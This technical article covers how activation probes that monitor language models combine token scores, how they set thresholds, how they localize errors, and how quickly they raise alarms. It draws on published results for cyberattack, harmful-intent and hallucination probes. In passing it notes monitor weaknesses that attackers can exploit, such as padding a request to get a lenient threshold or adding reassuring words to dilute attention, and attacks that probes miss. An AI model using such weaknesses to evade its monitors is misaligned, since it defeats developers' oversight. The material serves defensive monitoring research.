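A probe that scores every token produces 200 scores for a 200-token text, and the monitor needs a rule to combine them into one verdict. This rule can differ from the one used in training. For example, a developer can train a probe on average scores and then base the verdict on the highest score. The rule affects which texts the monitor can catch and how quickly false alarms increase with text length.

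### Seven rules and one example

Let zₜ be the logit of token t in a text of T tokens. Suppose three adjacent tokens in the middle of the text have a logit of +4 and all others have −2. The table shows the text's score for T = 200 and T = 2,000. A score above 0 corresponds to a probability above 0.5.

| Rule | Formula | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | z_T | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_T)/T | −1.91 | −1.99 |
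| Maximum | max zₜ | 4 | 4 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ e^(zₜ/τ) zₜ / Σ e^(zₜ/τ), with τ = 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Learned attention | Σ e^(aₜ) zₜ / Σ e^(aₜ) | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of w adjacent logits, with w = 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | max mₜ, where mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁, with α = 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

In the attention rule, aₜ is a second learned score that determines how much token t counts. The example assumes aₜ is 5 for the three high tokens and 0 for the rest. The EMA starts from m₀ = 0.

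The settings can matter as much as the choice of rule. With a window of ten tokens instead of five, the highest rolling mean falls from 1.6 to −0.2. McKenzie and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 5, which would give −1.7 here, close to the ordinary mean, instead of 3.2. An EMA with α = 0.1 rises only to −0.37 at the three tokens. Its value at the first token is higher (−0.2) because it starts from 0, so a developer who uses a small α should ignore the first few values or start the average lower.

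Every rule except the last-token rule can run while the model is still writing. The mean needs a running sum and a count, and the rolling mean needs the last w logits. For attention, the monitor can keep the two sums in the formula and add one term to each for every new token. As Kramár and colleagues point out, this means it doesn't have to go back over the whole text each time.

However, a running mean can give a different verdict from the mean of the complete text. If the three high tokens come first, the running mean is 4 after the third token and −1.91 at the end. A monitor that blocks a text as soon as the score exceeds 0 would block this one, although the complete text would pass. The same can happen with softmax weights and attention. The maximum, the highest rolling mean and the highest EMA never fall as the text continues, so later text can't reverse an alarm.

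### False alarms in long texts

Taking the maximum score catches three high-scoring tokens in a text of any length, but it also lets any harmless token cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the monitor flags 18% of harmless 200-token texts (1 − 0.999^200) and 86% of harmless 2,000-token texts. To flag only 1% of the longer texts, the developer would need a threshold that only about one in 200,000 harmless tokens exceeds.

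Real tokens are not independent. The table compares three assumptions that all give the same average rate of 0.1% per token.

| How false alarms occur | 200-token texts flagged | 2,000-token texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18% | 86% |
| In runs of ten tokens | 2% | 18% |
| Only in one text in 20, at 2% per token | 4.9% | 5% |

False alarms may occur on several tokens in a row because neighbouring activations are similar. They may also be concentrated in certain texts, for instance because a probe for chemical weapons reacts to ordinary chemistry. In that case, the length of a text has little effect on whether it is falsely flagged, but the monitor repeatedly flags the same chemists.

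The developer therefore has to choose the threshold using scores from whole harmless texts that cover the same range of lengths as in real use. A threshold chosen on 200-token texts will usually be too low for 2,000-token texts if the verdict depends on the maximum token score, or on a count of high-scoring tokens, as in the streaming content monitor. Separate thresholds for short and long texts would keep the false-positive rates similar, but an attacker could then get the more lenient threshold by padding a request with harmless text.

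### Short training prompts and very long test prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested most of these rules on much longer texts. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each prompt has one label. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack prompts and similar harmless requests, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened.

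The training set had about 3,200 prompts, none of them long, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training hardware. To make long test prompts, the researchers combined short requests with large amounts of code. The harmless test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they were built on requests that also appeared in the training data.

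Most of the probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter vector yₜ. Several "heads", usually ten, then score this vector, each with its own list of weights vₕ. In an attention probe, every head computes a weighted average over the tokens. The new design, MultiMax, uses each head's highest score instead and adds up the results:

score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

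Different heads can respond to different tokens, as with the feature-wise maximum. In rolling attention, another new design, each head computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

The table shows the error rates. The weighted error also covers jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, and it counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

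| Rule | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| EMA | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax at run time, attention in training | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
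| MultiMax in both | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The mean fails on long attacks because of dilution. A 20-token request makes up only 0.002% of a 900,000-token prompt.

Attention has a similar problem. For those 20 tokens to have half of the total weight, each must have about 45,000 times the weight of an average other token, so its attention score aₜ must be 10.7 higher. In a 200-token prompt, a difference of 2.2 is enough. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such large differences. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. This contradicts their stated reason for developing MultiMax, which is that attention raises too many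 false alarms on long prompts.

When the researchers trained a probe with attention and then used the maximum at run time, it caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. A likely reason is that a token with a very low attention weight barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't penalize a high score on that token. The maximum ignores the attention weights, so it picks up these high scores. Using MultiMax in training as well reduced the false alarms to 7.8%, but the probe then missed more short attacks. A version with 20 heads instead of 10 flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

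Rolling attention is the best compromise among the probes in the table trained only on short prompts. Its ten-token window limits dilution, and a single high-scoring token has less influence than under a plain maximum. An attention probe trained with long prompts had a slightly lower weighted error but cost 22 times as much to train. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 designs. This produced a variant of MultiMax with a weighted error of 2.5%, although the search used some long prompts to compare candidates.

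Kramár and colleagues chose every threshold on short prompts, so the table partly reflects a mismatch between those thresholds and longer texts. Some of the maximum-based probes might have done much better on long prompts with a higher threshold, but the study reports no AUROC for these tests.

The combining rule also can't make up for every gap in the training data. Rolling attention missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Still, the design mattered far more than random variation between training runs. The typical weighted error was 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the mean. Choosing the best of 100 training runs typically lowered the error by only 0.003.

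### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

According to the study's text, the best probe outperforms all the language models, but in its results table Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, and the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade, which combines a probe with a language model, can do better than either alone. The probe accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and the language model decides the rest.

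To find the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues first send every prompt to the language model. They then reassign prompts to the probe from the two ends of the ranking, always choosing the end where each avoided call adds the least error. This sometimes reduces the error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong. For instance, Flash flagged 14% of the harmless security questions, while the rolling attention probe flagged only 7%.

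A cascade of this probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The version with the lowest error sends 8% of prompts to Flash according to one part of the study and about 3% according to another. Most of the error margins overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. In earlier tests by Anthropic, an EMA probe was one of the two best first stages for a cascade and cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without significantly worsening the results.

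McKenzie and colleagues used a simpler method to choose the uncertain cases. They sent those closest to the median probe score to a second classifier, then averaged its score with the probe's. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second classifier, sending 40% of cases worked as well as using that model for all of them. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary cases. If only 1% of real traffic is high-stakes, nearly all the cases around the median will be ordinary, and the method will waste most of its calls to the second classifier on them.

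### Requiring several windows to agree

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms in expert conversations. A harmless discussion of biology can contain the same terms as a request for help with a biological weapon, and a probe that relies on its highest token scores may react to a few of these terms.

Their probe learns from exchange labels. Like the probe by Cunningham and colleagues, it first averages the logits over windows of 16 tokens. Let z̄ₜ be the average for the window that ends at token t. The score of an exchange in training is the mean of the eight highest z̄ₜ, and the loss compares this score with the label. For harmless exchanges only, the loss also includes a small penalty on uneven window scores:

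penalty = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here the weight pₜ = sigmoid(z̄ₜ/2) is larger for higher-scoring windows, and μ is the average of z̄ₜ with the same weights. The penalty discourages isolated peaks. He and colleagues don't apply it to harmful exchanges, where a harmful passage should stand out from the rest.

On two sets of biological conversations, with Llama-3.1-8B as the monitored model, the study reports that the new method increased recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% compared with the method of Cunningham and colleagues. This almost certainly means percentage points, because another gain in the same sentence, 16.80%, is the difference between scores of 82.15% and 65.35%. AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982.

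The 16.80-point gain is in AUROC measured only over false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Using the eight highest windows accounts for 13.5 points of the gain, and the penalty accounts for the rest. On chemical conversations, the gain by the same measure was between 1.6 and 7.9 points, depending on the model. The choice of activations mattered more on those conversations. Reading the output of one component of each layer, before the layer adds it to the token's vector, was 7 to 12 points better than reading the vector itself.

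He and colleagues attribute the improvement to requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict. But the windows can overlap almost entirely. One high token is part of 16 neighbouring windows and raises them all equally, so if the other tokens have equal scores, the mean of the eight highest windows equals the highest window's score. The same is true for any run of up to nine high tokens. In the 200-token example, both values are −0.875. The protection against isolated words therefore comes mostly from the 16-token average, which the older method also uses. The new method may work better because its loss is computed from one combined score for each exchange, whereas the older method adds up a separate loss for each window.

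The eight-window rule is also used only in training, and an EMA replaces it at run time. An α of 0.1 worked best for both methods, and performance fell steadily as α rose. The latest four tokens have 34% of the weight with α = 0.1 but 94% with α = 0.5, the value used in the Gemini study, where the EMA therefore behaves almost like a maximum. This may partly explain why the EMA flagged so many long harmless prompts there, although nobody has tested the smaller value in that study.

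The method doesn't fully solve the problem it was designed for. All the probes did worse on 448 harmless prompts, such as requests to correct a typo or solve a crossword clue, that contained alarming biological terms. Most of them, including the new one, also flagged questions about how to win a computer game in which the player spreads a disease. Long conversations between experts remain difficult because the technical terms can keep the scores high throughout.

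### Brief, spread-out and late evidence

When the evidence is brief, taking the maximum over short windows usually works best. The window's length is limited by the shortest passage the monitor must catch. If harmful tokens score +4 and the others −2, as in the example, a window's mean is above 0 only if the window is less than three times as long as the passage. Catching three harmful tokens therefore requires a window of at most eight tokens, and catching a wrong year that spans two tokens requires one of at most five. Instructions that run to hundreds of tokens allow a much longer window, which reduces false alarms.

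Rules that draw on all the tokens work better when the evidence is spread across a text. He and colleagues also tested their method on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, where texts average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. On medical reports with Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 80% on their version of AUROC, compared with 88% for the mean and 90% for attention. A report can be high-stakes because of the patient's overall condition, even if no single passage proves it.

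Attention can adapt to either kind of evidence, but only if it learns suitable weights. McKenzie and colleagues describe a prompt about a jammer, a device that blocks radio signals. Their probe gave the word "jammer" a high score for stakes but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the prompt as low-stakes. An attacker could exploit this by adding reassuring words.

The research group EleutherAI compared attention with simpler rules on two small Gemma models and two collections of classification tasks. On MOSAIC, a collection that includes jailbreak prompts, news articles and product reviews, the mean did better than the last token, and attention with eight heads mostly did better than the mean. Attention with one head had mixed results. On the other collection, Neurons in a Haystack, the last token did better than the mean, and attention with eight heads did not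 clearly improve on the last token.

That result is surprising, because EleutherAI's attention probe also learns a weight for position, so it can imitate a last-token probe. But a probe that can represent the right rule may not learn it from the available data. The comparison also trained attention differently from the simpler rules, which may have affected the results. EleutherAI concludes that attention is mostly about as good as whichever of the two simpler rules suits the data. A developer who knows where the evidence is may therefore gain little from attention.

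The last token is a good choice when the evidence is complete only at the end, or when a follow-up question has made the model draw on its whole answer. It is risky when the response ends with an ordinary phrase such as "I hope this helps". The sandbagging experiment also showed that a change in format can help one reading and harm another.

If a monitor has to catch both brief and spread-out evidence, it can apply two rules to the same token scores, such as the highest rolling mean and the overall mean, and raise an alarm when either crosses its own threshold. The extra computation is negligible. If each rule flags 0.5% of harmless texts, the two together flag at most 1%, whether or not their errors are independent. To stay within that 1%, each rule needs a stricter threshold than it would if used alone.

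## Checking whether a probe points to the right tokens

A monitor can classify a text correctly while giving its highest scores to the wrong tokens, such as a full stop after the error. Its AUROC on whole texts could be perfect, but its token scores wouldn't show a reader which details to check.

In *SingProbe Technical Report*, Ant Group trained probes with the same design, data and base model, and changed only the training method. The response AUROC in the table uses the highest token score in each response, while the token AUROC compares every token's score with that token's own label. Both are averages over three benchmarks.

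| Training loss | Response AUROC | Token AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Response label copied to every token | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Softmax weights, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp's loss | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe's loss | 0.989 | 0.948 |

Kelp's loss gives the best verdicts but the worst localization. This makes sense because the loss fixes the scores at the start and end of a response but not the point where they rise. The original Kelp monitor uses a different network, so this result may not apply to it.

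Another weakness of tests on already marked spans is that they ignore the tokens outside those spans. Obeso and colleagues compute AUROC over annotated entities, using the highest token score in each. The annotator has already found the details, so the probe only has to separate the false ones from the correct ones. In the botanist's biography, 264 of the 300 tokens don't affect the result, so a probe could flag all of them and keep the same AUROC, even though a display that underlined them all would be useless.

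### Precision, recall and overlap

Three measures cover the whole text. Let F be the set of tokens that the probe flags and G the set that the annotator marked as wrong:

- Token precision = |F ∩ G| / |F|, the share of flagged tokens that are wrong.
- Token recall = |F ∩ G| / |G|, the share of wrong tokens that the probe flags.
- Overlap = |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Its usual name is intersection over union.

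Suppose a 20-token sentence ends with the false date "3 May 1851", which is four tokens long, and contains no other labelled detail. Probe A flags only the last token, "51", while Probe B flags the whole sentence.

| Probe | Tokens flagged | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both probes pass the span-maximum test because each gives at least one token of the date a high score. Their overlap scores are also similar, even though they make opposite mistakes, so a developer should always report precision and recall as well.

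Probe A would serve a reader better, provided the display extends the mark from "51" to the whole date, because Probe B leaves the reader to work out which part of the sentence is doubtful. Probe B is better for a second-stage checker, which can't search the web for "51" without knowing whose birth or which book it refers to. If the system passes on the surrounding sentence with every flag, Probe A works just as well for the checker.

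A is the better choice for an automatic stop, but the user will already have seen "3 May 18" unless the system holds back the latest few tokens. B would stop the answer 16 tokens before the date, when the model could still have written the correct date.

Published scoring rules treat such cases differently. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for errors in scientific peer reviews, has a lenient rule that requires only one shared token, which both probes pass, and an exact rule, which both fail. *ToolHACE* (2026) requires an overlap above 0.75, and both probes fail that too. This threshold is much stricter for short spans. A detector that misses nine tokens of a 40-token passage still passes (31/40 = 0.775), but one that misses a single token of a four-token date scores exactly 0.75 and fails. *SOPO* (2026) counts characters instead of tokens, which makes it easier to compare models with different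 tokenizers.

The result also depends on how much text the annotator marks. If the right date is 3 May 1857, only the token "51" is wrong. When the annotator marks only that token, probe A's overlap rises from 0.25 to 1 and probe B's falls from 0.2 to 0.05. *Enoki* warns that annotators often mark a phrase containing the error rather than just the error, which penalises the more precise detector. Test labels should therefore cover only the smallest piece of text that is wrong.

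Accuracy cannot replace these measures. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), detectors marked hallucinated spans with 95% to 96% accuracy, but their best F1 was 0.35. Probes A and B, which both fail to mark the date properly, have F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.33.

### The first token of an error

Some tokens of a false detail are much easier to detect than others. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied answers by four models in RAGTruth. Each model's answers contained between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens. For each token, they recomputed the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens and derived several measures of uncertainty, including entropy, which is high when many different tokens are plausible.

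They then compared the first, second and later tokens of the spans with tokens outside them. For the first token, entropy and perplexity had an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every measure was only slightly above 0.5, probably because the first token largely determines the ones that follow. Many surnames are possible before "Vis", but after it, "ser" is an obvious continuation whether or not Visser is the right person.

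The 0.8 figure may overstate how well uncertainty reveals errors. Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of false spans with correct tokens in general, most of which don't begin a name or date. Several tokens are also plausible at the start of a correct name, so entropy may partly detect where a detail starts. The results for the first token also varied a lot between responses.

If every token in a seven-token span is labeled 1, six of the seven positive labels are on tokens whose uncertainty is hardly different from that of correct text. Training a probe on these labels token by token encourages it to rely on something else the tokens share, such as being in the middle of a name. A loss that requires only one high score per span avoids this.

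But the study doesn't justify labelling only the first token. It measured output probabilities, while a probe reads activations, and a later token's activation can also reflect the earlier part of the name through attention. A developer should measure the probe's AUROC at each position in the span before changing the labels.

The study also shows why token recall can be misleading. A detector that flags only the first token of every seven-token error has a token recall of just 14%, even though it catches every error. Researchers should therefore also report the share of error spans with at least one flagged token.

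### One probe to find entities and another to judge them

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues use two probes. The first is a small transformer that reads one layer of Gemma-3-12B and predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the previous token. It can therefore distinguish two adjacent entities, which would be merged if tokens were only labeled "entity" or "other text". The second probe reads two layers across all the tokens of an entity and estimates whether the entity is hallucinated.

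The researchers found this split critical for catching a high share of hallucinations. That is plausible, because recognising a date and checking whether it is right require different information. The second probe can also learn which tokens of an entity matter. But it can't run until the entity is complete, so the user will see a false name unless the system delays displaying it.

The second probe's AUROC of 0.94 applies only to entities the annotator marked. The table gives the two probes' combined results on answers by a trained version of Gemma, averaged over three runs.

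| | Corrections inserted during writing | Answer left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated entities per answer | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Of these, caught | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| False flags per answer | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Precision | 85% | 88% |
| Recall | 56% | 61% |

The gap between an AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of about 60% comes partly from the threshold, not only from entities that the first probe missed. The researchers fixed the threshold at 0.7 without tuning it, and a lower one would have caught more false entities. To find the cause, a developer should count separately how many false entities the first probe overlooks and how many the second one wrongly accepts.

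The matching rule also allows loose boundaries. A flag can match a hallucinated entity if more than half of either piece of text lies within the other. If the flagged text contains the whole entity, the flag counts as correct without further checks. Probe B's 20-token flag would therefore pass automatically, while a language model would have to decide whether probe A's single-token flag is correct. So these figures measure whether the system found the right detail, but not whether it marked the right tokens.

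Grading one proposal with the probes used to reward corrections and retractions in training costs about 0.04 cents, about 90 times less than the 3.5 cents in search fees for the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison leaves out Gemini's other fees, which would increase the saving, and the one-off cost of labelling the probes' training data, which would reduce it.

### Delay from onset to alarm

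For a monitor that acts while the model is writing, localization is largely a question of timing:

delay = position of the first alarm − position of the onset

A delay of 30 means that the alarm came 30 tokens after the harm or error began, and a negative delay means that it came before. For harmful or false text, an alarm before the onset should count as a probe error even if the whole response is classified correctly, because the same opening could have continued harmlessly. For agents, the delay can be measured in steps instead of tokens.

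The median delay can hide premature alarms. If a monitor has delays of −60, −40, 5, 6 and 90 tokens on five responses, its median delay is only 5 tokens, although two of the five alarms were premature. A developer should separately report the share of premature alarms, the median delay of the other alarms, and the share of harmful responses with no alarm.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that AUROC reveals little about timing. They studied responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of normal validation responses raised an alarm, then measured when the first alarm came relative to the start of the loop.

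| Monitored model | Monitor | Response AUROC | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Linear probe | 0.999 | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe | 0.999 | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 0.992 | 108 tokens after |
| Apertus-8B | Flags the last token if the response reaches the length limit | 0.999 | 3,276 tokens after |

The last monitor ignores the content entirely, but it gets a near-perfect AUROC because every loop runs to the limit.

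In this study an early alarm is a success, because the aim is to prevent the loop. Delay can be measured the same way for harmful text, but there a negative delay is a failure. De Negri and colleagues also compare each monitor with random alarms at the same false alarm rate, which is useful in both cases. On Apertus, 25% of the random monitor's first alarms came before the loop, compared with 66% for the linear probe. Without this comparison, a monitor could look good or bad just because onsets in the test data tend to come late.

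Onset labels seem to improve timing more than detection. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tests a streaming safety monitor called ToRA on 813 unsafe responses. With onset labels from a teacher model and a 5% false alarm rate, ToRA detected 83.6% of the responses with a median delay of 5 tokens. Without those labels, it detected 85.0%, but the median delay was 25 tokens. The version without onset labels was trained only once, so the small difference in detection means little. But the difference in delay is large, and a test of verdicts alone would have missed it.

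Comparisons between monitors also depend on the alarm rule. Qwen3Guard-Stream had a median delay of 7 tokens in the same test, but it needs two consecutive unsafe tokens to raise an alarm, while ToRA needs only one. At a 1% false alarm rate, the delay was 17 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 8.3 for ToRA.

### A test procedure

The following procedure needs a few hundred responses, preferably written by the monitored model itself:

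1. **Mark the errors.** Annotators mark the smallest wrong piece of text, or the onset if the harm continues to the end. They should not be the people or models that labelled the training data. *Run One, Get Two* notes that one language model annotated both SingProbe's training data and the onsets in SingStreamBench, Ant Group's benchmark, on which SingProbe does particularly well.
2. **Fix the threshold.** Choose it on separate harmless or error-free responses and leave it unchanged.
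3. **Score every token.** Report precision, recall and overlap on the whole text, along with the share of errors that have at least one flagged token.
4. **Measure the delay.** Count premature and missing alarms separately, and compare the results with random alarms.
5. **Shift the labels.** Move each label to a different place in the same response and calculate the scores again.
6. **Change one word.** Run the probe on pairs of texts that are identical except for the word that makes one of them false.

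Shifting the labels shows whether a probe reacts to the marked tokens or to the whole passage. In the example, the false date occupies tokens 17 to 20. Moving the labels to tokens 13 to 16 reduces probe A's precision and recall to 0, as it should. Probe B's stay at 0.2 and 1, so its flags don't show where in the sentence the error is.

The result also depends on where the labels move. Any probe that has learned to score names and dates will do worse if the labels move to words like "and". A stricter test moves each label from a false date to a correct one in the same response. If the scores barely change, the probe probably recognises dates, or unreliable responses, but not false dates.

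For the last step, suppose one text ends with "born on 3 May 1857", which is true, and the other with "born on 3 May 1851". Because of causal attention, a probe that scores tokens as they appear gives both texts the same scores before the changed token, so any flag there is a false alarm in the true version. The developer subtracts one text's scores from the other's from the changed token onwards. If the largest difference is at "51", the probe points to the error. If it is at the next full stop, the probe has detected the error but would mark the wrong place.

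A probe could pass this test just by flagging unlikely words, so in some pairs the true word should be the more surprising one, such as "Canberra" instead of "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. These pairs can't replace a test on the model's own errors, because the model didn't generate the inserted words.

With harmful text, changing one word is usually not enough. For SingStreamBench, Ant Group took the safe openings of existing responses and had a language model continue them safely. In other examples, a disclaimer, background information or answers to harmless questions come before the harmful part. The core version has 210 manually checked examples. When a safe and a harmful response share an opening, an alarm during that opening should count as an error in both, because it would stop both.
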